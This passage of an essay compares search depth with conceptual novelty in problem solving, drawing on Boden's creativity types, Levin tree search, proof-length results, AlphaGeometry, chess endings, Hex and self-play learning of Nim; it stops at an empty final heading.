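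These players had the concepts they needed. They knew the pieces, the rules and the goal, and all the experts in the first study found the mate in three once the distraction was removed. They could also search deeply enough, since the line they missed was two moves shorter than the one they found. Leela's network has a similar problem when its later layers drop a winning move for a safer one. A solver can therefore miss a solution for reasons unrelated to search depth or conceptual novelty, and an experimenter who looks only at the failure may not be able to tell what caused it.

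### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The puzzles are small-scale examples of changing a representation. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in terms that also apply to art and science. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) turns these three kinds into search procedures for language models.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. As a procedure, it takes a mechanism that works in a distant setting and applies it to the current problem. Exploratory creativity looks for new possibilities inside an existing conceptual space without changing its rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow solutions that the old space excluded. For this last kind, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani separate the requirements that define a task from the assumptions that a solver may drop. The nine-dot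 problem requires the solver to use four lines, but the solver may drop the assumption that the lines must stay inside the square.

Exploratory creativity resembles what a chess engine does, and transformational creativity resembles conceptual novelty as defined here. Combinational creativity is harder to place. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) divides it into association, analogy and blending, and the 2026 version of the study tests all three on 35 language models. In one analogy, a model matched the dust mites in a mattress with the barnacles on a blue whale, then extended the analogy from the vacuum cleaner to a drone that grooms whales. Blending requires a single new concept with features that neither source has.

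Models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on blending than on the other two tasks, because they had trouble finding an abstraction that both sources shared. The 75 people who tried the tasks also found blending hardest, and they scored below nearly every model on all three. These results are decent evidence that current models can make unfamiliar combinations on request. But the tasks used random pairs with no problem to solve, so the results are much weaker evidence that models can find the one combination a particular problem needs.

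Boden also separated two senses of "new". An idea can be new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, which she called psychological creativity, or new in all of history, which she called historical creativity. Every historically new idea is also new to the first person who has it, but the reverse rarely holds. A student who works out the colour argument alone is creative only in the psychological sense, because the argument is some eighty years old.

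A task's difficulty depends on whether the idea it requires is new to the solver, because a solver can't use an idea it doesn't have, even if many other people have it. Whether the idea is new to everyone matters in cases such as open problems in mathematics, where nobody can supply it.

### Five grades of novelty

These distinctions suggest a rough scale, ordered by how much of the representation has to change.

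| Grade | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual move | Nothing; the solver tries an operator it normally ignores | Sacrificing a queen |
| A new combination of known tools | Operators that the solver has used only separately now work together | Transferring a mechanism from one field to another |
| A new object or definition | The states include something they did not include before | Counting squares by colour; the exclusive-or in Nim |
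| A new theory | Many objects and rules change together | The atomic nucleus |
| A new question | The goal changes | From "How do I cover this board?" to "Which boards can dominoes cover?" |

The discovery of the atomic nucleus illustrates the fourth row. At the start of the twentieth century, J. J. Thomson's model described the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons embedded in it, which implied that alpha particles fired at an atom should pass straight through. In 1909 Ernest Rutherford, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that some of them bounced off in all directions. Adding one quantity to Thomson's model would not have been enough to explain this. Rutherford later concluded that most of the atom's mass was concentrated in a tiny nucleus, which changed physicists' view of what an atom consisted of and which experiments made sense.

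The scale measures the size of the change, which McCarthy warned is separate from difficulty. Anyone can ask a new question about dominoes in a few seconds, but every living grandmaster may miss an unusual chess move. An unusual move involves no conceptual novelty, because the solver already had the operator. A new object, theory or question does involve conceptual novelty if the solver cannot solve the problem without it. Whether a new combination does depends largely on how many combinations the solver would have to try.

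### Move 37 and a trick from the textbook

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, and some of the professionals commenting on the game first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind put the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. People often cite the move as proof that a machine can be creative.

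On the scale above, the move was unusual. A Go board has 361 points, and any beginner could have listed this one among the legal options. The rules, stones and goal had not changed. AlphaGo found the move using trained networks and search inside a fixed space. In Boden's terms this is exploration, however surprising the result.

However, a move is different from the reason for it. If professionals later explained move 37 with a strategic principle they had not known, the principle was a new object for them, although the move was not. AlphaGo produced only a choice of move and an estimate of the chance of winning, so any principle had to come from the people who studied the game afterwards.

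A second hard case comes from mathematics tests for language models. Inspired by Boden's types, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of generalization, two of which correspond closely to depth and novelty. Exploratory generalization means solving larger or deeper instances of a familiar kind of problem with a familiar method. For example, a model is trained to count rectangles in an octagon and tested on a twelve-sided shape. Transformative generalization means solving problems where the trained method fails and a different one is needed.

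One of their transformative examples concerns counting words. The training problem asks how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The method is to count the words with three c's, then two, then one, which gives 130 in total. The test problem asks for the number of words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with *n*. But almost every word is allowed, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

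Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick in combinatorics, but it is new to a solver that has only ever listed cases. A language model has usually been trained on many textbooks before an experimenter trains it further, so it may already have learned the trick even if the experiment's training set doesn't include it. In that case the model has to recall the method and recognize that it applies, which is closer to the chess players' problem with the smothered mate than to inventing a method.

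The same puzzle can also be more novel to one person than to another. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better than other people on the damaged chessboard but got less of an "Aha!" from it. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that the two groups performed alike on a puzzle about eight coins, where knowledge of chess is no help. The experts apparently did better on the chessboard because they were used to thinking about the colours of squares, so the idea it required was hardly new to them.

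### Where the boundary is vague

Any new definition is made of older parts. The exclusive-or needs only binary digits and the notion of an odd number, and Charles Bouton had both before he solved Nim. The colour of a square is just as easy to define, by whether the sum of its row and column numbers is odd or even. One could therefore argue that a "new object" is always a new combination of known tools, and that the third grade is part of the second.

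Results in formal logic show what is wrong with this argument. Resolution, a standard method for proving statements by computer, combines simple claims until it reaches a contradiction. If it uses only the variables in McCarthy's original description of the damaged chessboard, the length of even the shortest proof grows exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs exist if the program may introduce additional variables. These can be defined from the old ones, so they don't let the program express anything new, but without them the proof for a large board is too long to write down. It is a separate question whether finding such variables is itself a search in a larger space.

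It is also not always clear which idea a solver is missing. The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd found a proof of the domino result that doesn't use colour. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares to cover there, and the same reasoning applies to each row in turn. An odd number of vertical dominoes therefore crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes their total odd. Turning the board sideways shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total number of dominoes must then be even, but a covering needs 31. Since someone can solve the puzzle without thinking of colour, we can say at most that a solver needs one of a set of ideas, and the others in the set may not have been found yet.

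Psychologists have had similar trouble sorting puzzles by type, and they have no agreed definition of an insight problem. *What makes an insight problem?* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2004) discusses a classification that counts fifteen puzzles as pure insight problems and five as hybrids. The nine-dot problem is a hybrid because its solver has to drop an imaginary constraint and then still search for the right four lines.

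The hardest thing to establish is what a solver's representation contained at the start. The definition compares representations that a solver has with ones it lacks, but nobody can observe these directly in a person or a neural network. In the candle problem, everyone knows that a box can support things, yet more than half of Duncker's subjects failed to use that knowledge when the box was full of tacks. One could say that they had the idea and didn't apply it, or that for this problem they didn't have it. An experimenter can help distinguish these cases by giving a small hint. If a single word on a label produces the solution, the solver probably already had the idea, whereas a solver who lacks it will need someone to explain it.

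## Whether finding a new idea is search in a larger space

If a solver can define every new object in terms of old ones, it could in principle find the object it needs by trying definitions until one works. Conceptual novelty would then be another kind of search, with ideas in place of moves. The argument for this reduction has three premises:

1. Every idea has a finite written description.
2. A computer can list all finite descriptions, starting with the shortest.
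3. A solver that works through the list will eventually reach any idea a problem needs.

So finding a new idea is search, in a larger space than the one the solver started in.

The first premise is harder to deny than it looks. A grandmaster may not be able to put a feeling about a position into words, but Ruoss and colleagues' chess network performs some of the same evaluation, and its 270 million parameters can be written out as a list of numbers. The second premise is elementary mathematics. The third is incomplete, because reaching the right idea doesn't help unless the solver can recognise it.

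Nim is a good case for the argument, because a solver can test each proposed rule on small positions it has already worked out. But the size of the search depends heavily on the language in which the rules are written. The phrase "the exclusive-or of the heap sizes is zero" has 42 characters. With 26 letters, a space and a hyphen, there are about 6 × 10⁶⁰ strings of that length, far too many to try. In the programming language C, exclusive-or is one of about twenty operators that combine two numbers, so a solver that tried each operator on the heap sizes would find the rule within about twenty attempts. The idea is the same in both languages, but the search in C is short because the language's designers had already included exclusive-or among its few operators.

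### Simon, Wiggins and Gowers

Herbert Simon's theory of problem solving left open where representations come from, but he thought search could also explain much of scientific discovery. With Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, he developed BACON, a program that finds equations in tables of numbers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) explains that BACON used rules of thumb such as looking for constant ratios, products and differences.

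Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the length of its year, *P*, shows how this works. When two quantities rise together, the program tries their ratio, and when one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. *D* and *P* rise together, so it computes *D*/*P*. That falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the two to get *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies again and gets a constant:

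| Planet | *D* (Earth = 1) | *P* (years) | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The search takes three steps, and the values in each column guide the choice of the next step. However, people had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare, and ratios and products as the operations to use. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and EURISKO, tried to generate concepts as well. King thinks no one has yet solved the problem of how a machine can change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

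Geraint Wiggins gave the most exact version of the reduction in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). He starts from Boden's account of creativity and adds a universe containing every possible concept. One set of rules picks out the part of the universe that counts as the current conceptual space, a second describes how a particular creator moves around, and a third determines which concepts are valuable. If the conceptual space were the whole universe, exploration could reach everything and nobody would need to transform the space.

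In practice the space is smaller, but its rules are strings of symbols, so a creator can explore the possible sets of rules. Boden's transformational creativity is then exploratory creativity in the space of rule sets. A new set of rules is valuable if it leads to at least one valuable concept that the old set did not.

Wiggins still distinguishes between the two levels. He thinks that to transform its space, a creator has to be aware, in some sense, of the rules it is using, but that it can explore without this awareness. He also separates concepts that the rules exclude from concepts that the rules allow but the creator's technique cannot reach. The chess masters who missed the mate in three had the second problem, since the rules of chess allowed the move and only their way of searching kept them from finding it.

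But his framework does not explain how to find a good change. When a creator's technique finds nothing of value, Wiggins suggests using a valuable concept to guide the change in technique, but he sees no clear way to choose that concept automatically "except at random or by use of an oracle". An oracle here is any outside source of the right answer, such as a user or, if feasible, a systematic search. Judging a new set of rules also takes a lot of work, because the creator may have to complete a whole search under those rules to learn whether they produce anything valuable.

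The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers has a more practical version of the claim. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he argued that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades, and he examined how people keep their own searches small. He has since worked on "motivated" proofs, in which every step comes from a natural process of search.

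His group is building software to enforce this. Under the plan Gowers described in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* in September 2025, users can only select expressions already on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. They cannot type anything in. To prove that some object exists, a user can leave it blank, carry on with the proof, and note which properties it would need. For example, to show that some number is larger than both of two positive numbers *a* and *b*, the user leaves *x* blank and finds that it must satisfy *x* > *a* and *x* > *b*. The sum *a* + *b* is then an obvious choice.

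If every known proof had a version like this, the reduction would hold in a much stronger sense than the three premises establish. Mathematicians would be finding their ideas through short searches with ordinary moves, whether or not they noticed. It is still only a hope that every proof has such a version. Gowers gives the solution of the cap-set problem as an example of a proof that looks hard to motivate, because it uses polynomials in a way that seems like magic and the earlier paper that introduced this technique did not explain where the idea came from. He also expects the database to contain both easy arguments that are hard to motivate and arguments that are harder to follow but easier to motivate. These two kinds of difficulty are close to conceptual novelty and search depth, respectively.

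### When nothing shows that you are getting closer

A combination lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a million settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 60 attempts. If the lock clicks only when all six are right, the thief may need all million. The possible settings and the solution are the same in both cases, but feedback on each dial lets the thief add the attempts needed for each one instead of multiplying them. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses a related effect by restarting a search from intermediate points.

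BACON gets feedback as it searches, because each column of the table gives a clue to the next. A defender of the reduction needs similar clues for new ideas in general, and Gowers's own work shows why this is difficult. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, considers how a mathematician might think of using the Baire category theorem. The theorem helps when one object has to satisfy infinitely many conditions at once. In suitable spaces, such an object exists if each condition holds for "almost all" objects, in a precise sense. For instance, each condition "*x* is not equal to this fraction" rules out only one number, so some number differs from every fraction.

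An experienced mathematician stuck on such a problem might replace the goal "find one *x* that meets every condition" with "show that almost every *x* meets each condition". It is hard to see from the symbols alone why this is progress, since the new goal requires proving much more about each condition. Gowers invented a notation that makes the improvement easier to see, but still found the notation unsatisfactory. He wrote that the improvement "is not a syntactic feature of the problem state". Mathematicians know from experience that this kind of change tends to help. One could add this knowledge to the program as a rule of thumb, but then a person has to supply the rule.

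The lack of a visible test also affects language models. In 2025 Gowers argued that models learn to guess and check from published proofs, because authors rarely mention their failed guesses or what they learned from them. He predicted that models trained this way would plateau and struggle with problems that experts did not find straightforward. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he has since suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends, and that he expects them to overcome this problem.

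In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test of progress for concepts. They point out that it is hard to reward a program for being interesting. Rewards for proofs are also very sparse, since one wrong step can ruin an attempt. Their system proposes conjectures from data, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to propose next.

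Aggarwal and colleagues tested their system on an episode from the history of geometry. Euler conjectured in 1758 that the number of vertices of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians later explained the difference using homology, an algebraic way of describing holes. Given data on surfaces and knowledge of linear algebra, the system recovered the concept of homology and related two definitions of Euler's quantity. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, and the results supported their view that the interaction between conjecture and proof was important.

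This is some of the best evidence for the reduction, because it shows that a system can get useful feedback before it has the finished concept. But the researchers knew which concept they wanted. They also gave the system matrices recording how the corners, edges and faces of each surface fit together, which they acknowledge is a somewhat modern way to present the data. Much of the historical difficulty was in deciding that this was the information to record.

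Some ideas lack even a final test. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises the possibility of fertile fields of mathematics based on new axioms that are essentially impossible to found in existing systems. A computer could list axioms, but a proof checker can confirm only what follows from an axiom, not whether the axiom is worth adopting. The solver could therefore reach the right axiom and have no reason to stop searching.

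### The price of an unlikely step

Suppose the solver does have a reliable final test. The search may still be so much larger that it becomes a different problem in practice. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a way to measure the length of an idea and the length of a search on the same scale. For an output *x*, his measure is

*Kt*(*x*) = the minimum of ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*),

taken over all programs *p* that produce *x*, where ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *t*(*p*) is the number of steps it runs for.

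The formula comes from a way of running every program at once. Each program of ℓ bits gets a share 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, so one that needs *t* steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × *t* total steps. The base-2 logarithm of this total is ℓ + log₂ *t*. Adding one bit to the program therefore increases the total as much as doubling its running time.

Suppose a brute-force program for a puzzle is 20 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, while a program that uses a clever idea is 35 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives scores of 60 and 45, so Levin's search would finish running the clever program first. The idea adds 15 bits to the program but reduces its running time by a factor of 2³⁰. An idea that added 100 bits would multiply the work by about 10³⁰, and no computer could find it this way.

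As with the rule for Nim, these lengths depend on the language. A concept the solver already has is like a built-in command that takes only a few bits to call, whereas a solver without the concept has to define it in full.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's idea to search trees. Their algorithm uses a policy, often a trained neural network, that gives each possible next step a prior probability, the chance that the solver proposes that step before any search. Multiplying these along a path gives the path's probability, π. The algorithm, Levin tree search, always continues from the position with the lowest *d*/π, where *d* is the number of steps taken to get there. For a solution of length *d* and probability π, the number of positions it expands is at most

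*N* ≤ *d*/π.

The proof uses the ratio of a path's length to its probability, which for the solution is *c* = *d*/π. The algorithm tries paths in increasing order of this ratio, so every path it has tried by the time it reaches the solution has a length of at most *c* times its probability. The probabilities of the separate paths add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most *c*.

A long solution has a low bound if its steps are familiar. If it takes 30 steps and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, then π = 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042 and the bound is 30/0.042, or about 700 expansions. A solution of only five steps, four with probability 0.9 and one with probability one in a million, has a bound of 5/(0.9⁴ × 10⁻⁶), or about 7.6 million expansions. A solution whose steps all have probability 0.9 would need about 106 steps to reach the same bound.

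These figures are upper limits, so a particular search could finish sooner. But *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound that differs from the upper one only by a factor depending on the depth of the tree and the number of options at each step. An improbable step therefore generally does require this algorithm to do a lot of searching. The main exception is when many paths lead to a solution. If half the paths at some depth succeed, sampling paths at random finds one very quickly, while Levin tree search may search an exponential number of positions first.

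The bound gives a partial answer to whether depth and novelty fit on one scale, because both raise *d*/π. Anything that makes the crucial step more probable, such as a hint or further training, reduces the search needed without shortening the solution. The words "bread" and "butter" on the damaged chessboard may have helped in this way. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same formula to guide a language model's reasoning, applying it to steps called "thoughts".

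Orseau and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. During training, the network behind the policy learned only from the easier levels that it managed to solve. It solved about 65% of the test levels in a single attempt, and all 1,000 with Levin tree search. The same search without a trained policy solved 88, with a limit of 100,000 expansions per level.

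A policy trained on easy cases can therefore solve harder ones with enough search. However, the expansions were spread very unevenly across levels, with about 2.7 million used on 998 of them and another 3.9 million on the last two.

If the policy gives the right step a probability of zero, the bound is infinite. Orseau and colleagues dealt with this by mixing 1% random moves into the policy, which reduced the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5 million. Sokoban has four possible moves, so every move then had a probability of at least one in 400. New ideas can't all be given a minimum probability in this way, because a solver has infinitely many definitions to choose from and cannot divide 1% equally among them. It has to favour some kinds of definition over others, and that choice is also part of its representation.

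The bound also applies to a single agent, such as a person solving a puzzle, but a win in a game has to hold against every reply. In the open mate in three, with its 900 lines of defence, the probability of one line does not measure how hard it is to find an answer to all of them. In the mate in ten, Black's replies are all forced, so White is in effect solving a puzzle alone and the bound applies.

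### How a definition can replace a long proof

The study of proof length gives exact examples of an idea replacing search. According to the pigeonhole principle, *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. In the logical version, *p*(*i*, *j*) means that pigeon *i* is in hole *j*, and the requirements are that every pigeon has a hole and no two pigeons share one. The task is to prove that these requirements contradict each other. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that resolution, the standard method, needs exponentially long proofs for this task, as it does for the damaged chessboard.

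Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the proof becomes short if it can define new variables. Let *q*(*i*, *j*) mean that pigeon *i* is in hole *j*, or that pigeon *i* is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole *j*. This amounts to removing the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon occupied. There are now *n* pigeons in *n* − 1 holes, and still no two share. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, an obvious contradiction.

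For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the proof starts with 110 variables and adds 330. A program that tried definitions blindly would have little chance of finding them. There are already 23,980 ways to join two of the original variables, or their negations, with "and", and each of Cook's variables needs two such combinations. But a single sentence can describe all 330 definitions, so the idea is short on Levin's measure even though the list is long. A solver has to search among general rules for making definitions, where finding the right rule supplies all the new variables at once.

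Researchers have seen similar gains on the damaged chessboard. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that Kissat, a leading program for problems of this kind, produces a proof of more than 65 million lines, called clauses, for a board of only 20 by 20. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere described an argument that is easier for a computer to find than the one about colours. It relies on different placements being interchangeable. For example, two dominoes that fill a two-by-two block can both lie flat or both stand upright, so the proof can rule out one arrangement without affecting whether a covering exists. Published proofs of this type handle boards of up to 50 by 50.

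These proofs use a more powerful rule of inference instead of new variables. The rule permits reasoning "without loss of generality". So the missing idea can be a new rule as well as a new object. *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (Buss and Thapen, 2019) shows that once new variables are allowed, several such rules have the same power as resolution with definitions.

Bryant and colleagues went further by adding variables that count. Their proof moves across the board one column at a time and adds up the dominoes that cross into the next column, counting each as 1 or 2 depending on the colour of the square it starts from. The total always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, until the last column, where it leads to a contradiction. With these counters, the proof stays under a million clauses for boards up to about 140 by 140. Reusing repeated parts of the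 argument extends this to 384 by 384, where the proof is shorter than the statement of the problem.

The same researchers give an even clearer comparison of search with and without an idea. A standard solver took 801 seconds to show that nine colours are not enough to colour a nine-by-nine board if squares a queen's move apart must differ. If nine colours were enough, every row, column and long diagonal would contain all nine, by the pigeonhole principle. When the researchers proved this once as a lemma and gave the solver the results, the solver took 0.26 seconds. On a ten-by-ten board, it failed to finish in an hour without the lemma and took 12.5 seconds with it.

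In the last two cases, people supplied the idea, so the experiments show how much search a good definition or lemma can save, but not how much search it takes to find one.

The philosopher George Boolos found a more extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). His premises describe a function *f* that grows extraordinarily fast, and a property *D*. The number 1 has the property, and whenever a number has it, so does the next. Boolos asks for a proof that *f*(5, 5) has it too. The obvious proof starts at 1 and goes up one number at a time, but *f*(5, 5) is far too large for that. Even *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Boolos showed that any proof in ordinary first-order logic, which can make general statements about objects but not about their properties, needs at least *f*(4, 4) symbols.

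A proof that quantifies over properties is short enough to print in a journal. It starts with the objects that have every property that 1 has and that always passes from one number to the next. It then shows that applying *f* to two such objects gives another, so *f*(5, 5) is one of them and must have *D*. Boolos's proof needs a more expressive language, whereas Cook's definitions only abbreviate what the old language could express. A search for a first-order proof could in principle have found one, but no physical computer could have written it down.

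### Adding a point in AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, separates the two kinds of work. Its deduction engine applies fixed geometric and algebraic rules to a problem's facts until it can derive nothing more. If the engine has not reached the goal, a language model adds an auxiliary construction, usually a new point, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram.

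A simple example is the proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. If *AB* = *AC*, the model can add *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. The three sides of triangle *ABD* then equal the corresponding sides of triangle *ACD*, so the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. *D* is not in the problem statement, so a solver has to think of adding it.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on about 100 million computer-generated proofs. They started from random diagrams, used the engine to derive whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point missing from the statement of the result, they treated that point as an auxiliary construction for the model to learn. Around 9% of the proofs included such a construction. In terms of Levin tree search, the training raised the prior probability of useful constructions.

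They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction alone | 14 |
| Deduction with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Deduction with the trained language model | 25 |

The deduction engine had already derived everything its rules allowed on the problems it failed, so more time would not have helped. For the engine alone, those problems were insight-limited in the strictest sense. Adding the language model made eleven of them solvable by search for the combined system.

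This strongly supports the reduction in one domain, but the domain is unusually favourable. The model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of constructions, and the engine can check quickly whether a new point helps. Some problems did not fit that vocabulary, so for AlphaGeometry 2, released in 2025, human developers expanded the language to express 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%.

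A new point is also a familiar kind of object. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a harder test proposed by the mathematician Michael Harris. He would give AlphaGeometry 2 the axioms of Euclidean geometry, let it generate constructions for as long as it takes, and see whether it rediscovers Euler's quantity for polyhedra. To succeed, the system would have to go beyond adding points and start counting vertices, edges and faces, which no problem had required.

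## Games in which an idea replaces search

Nim, chess and Hex have fixed rules, so a long enough search could settle any position. But in each game, people have found short arguments that settle positions far too deep to search in practice. Some of these arguments give every move, while others give only the result.

### Nim at any depth

A search can easily solve Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 because only 120 positions can arise, even though there are 431,128 ways to play the game out. The longest takes twelve moves.

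The exclusive-or gives the winning move without this work. For these heaps it is 010. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the middle column, so the winning move changes that digit to 0, reducing the heap to 1.

The same method works for any nonzero result. The player finds the leftmost column where the result has a 1 and chooses a heap that also has a 1 there. Such a heap must exist because the column holds an odd number of 1s. The player then reduces the heap to the number obtained by flipping its digits in every column where the result has a 1, which makes the new result zero. This move is legal because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap shrinks regardless of the digits to its right.

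Suppose the opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5 and cuts the 5 to 3. The heaps are 001, 100 and 011, and the result is 110. Only the heap of 4 has a 1 in the left column, and flipping its first two digits gives 010. The player therefore cuts it to 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 3 and a result of zero again.

The rule depends only on how a single move can affect the result, so it holds whether the game lasts twelve moves or a million.

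### Fortresses and corresponding squares

In some chess endings, the weaker side can set up a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break however long the game continues.

For example, suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on dark squares, and any number of pawns on the a-file. Black has only a king, which is on a8, the corner where the pawns would promote. The bishop can't attack a8 because it is a light square, and the pawns attack only squares on the b-file, so Black's king is never in check there.

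If Black's king steps from a8 to a7, b7 or b8, it can always go back. To guard a8, White's king would have to stand on another of those three squares, but they all touch one another and kings may not stand side by side. If a pawn promotes on a8 while Black's king is next to it, the king takes the new piece, which White can't defend. If White takes away all the king's moves while it stands on a8, the game is drawn by stalemate.

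An engine that counts material gives White a large advantage here. Searching further hardly changes its assessment, because White can move the bishop around for dozens of moves without losing anything. Many engines therefore contain a hand-written rule for this ending. Tablebases also solve the smaller versions, but none covers a crowded board where locked pawns keep the attacker out. On such a board, the defender needs an argument that every way in is closed, including those that begin with a sacrifice. Horwitz and Kling had no such argument for their knight fortress, although it looked convincing.

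Corresponding squares play the same role in endings where the kings manoeuvre around the pawns. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7. White wins if it is Black's turn, because Black's king must give way, but Black can draw if it is White's turn. A position in which a player would rather not move is called zugzwang.

White wins by getting the king to d6, e6 or f6, so Black has to guard all three squares. When White's king is on e5, Black can do this only from e7. Black must also answer Kd5 with Kd7 and Kf5 with Kf7. As long as White only moves the king between these squares, Black can look up each reply in a list of three pairs. Pushing the pawn changes the pairs, but Black can still draw with careful play.

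With more pawns, the pairs of corresponding squares can cover a large part of the board. Emanuel Lasker and Gustavus Reichhelm published a famous example in 1901. An engine may search a long series of king moves that all look alike, while a player with a map of the pairs can tell which move reaches the right square with the opponent to move.

In both endings, the defender has a set of safe positions and a way back into it after every move, as in Nim.

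### Hex, where the idea gives no moves

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One tries to connect the left and right edges, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so there are no draws.

The mathematician John Nash proved in the late 1940s that the first player can force a win in Hex on a board of any size. Hex can't end in a draw, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for the cell that already held the extra stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win as well. The players can't both win, so the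 first player must be the one with the winning strategy.

This is called a strategy-stealing argument. It fails in chess because an extra move can hurt the player who makes it, as in the pawn ending, where whoever has to move must give way with the king.

The proof makes Hex ultra-weakly solved on every board, but it doesn't identify a good move, even for the first turn. Finding good moves has taken a great deal of computer search. In 2013, Jakub Pawlewicz and Ryan Hayward announced solutions for every opening on the 9 by 9 board and for one opening on the 10 by 10. People usually play on boards that are 11 by 11 or larger.

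There is probably no rule for arbitrary Hex positions that is as quick to compute as the exclusive-or. Stefan Reisch showed in 1981 that deciding who wins from such positions is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient general method. An idea can therefore eliminate the search needed to determine who wins a game without reducing the search needed to find out how.

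### What self-play learned about Nim

People supplied all of these ideas. Nim is a convenient test of whether a learning program can find one on its own, because the correct answer is known for every position. The machine-learning researcher John Schulman suggested Nim in 2017 as a "unit test" for learning algorithms, in correspondence posted as *NIM/Deep Learning*.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested a program modelled on AlphaZero. The program starts with only the rules and plays against itself. Its network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games.

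They used boards of five, six and seven heaps, and allowed the search 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move. The network's estimates of who was winning became much less accurate as the boards grew:

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Correct win-or-loss estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

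With seven heaps, the network's preferred move was hardly better than a random one. These games are tiny compared with chess, and an ordinary program could solve every position in the largest of them.

More search didn't reliably help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Of more than four million simulations, only about nine (0.00021%) went to the winning move. Only 2,880 positions can arise from that board, so a search that ignored the network and stored its results would have finished almost at once. In a six-heap position where the network gave a lower probability to its losing move, the search found the winning move after 65,536 simulations.

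Zhou and Riis report that the search identified none of the three winning moves on the starting board with seven heaps. One of the moves they list seems to be an error, since taking three, not seven, from the heap of 9 makes the exclusive-or of the heap sizes zero. The other two are correct and received 1.15% and 0.65% of the simulations, whereas an even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

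### Why parity is hard to learn

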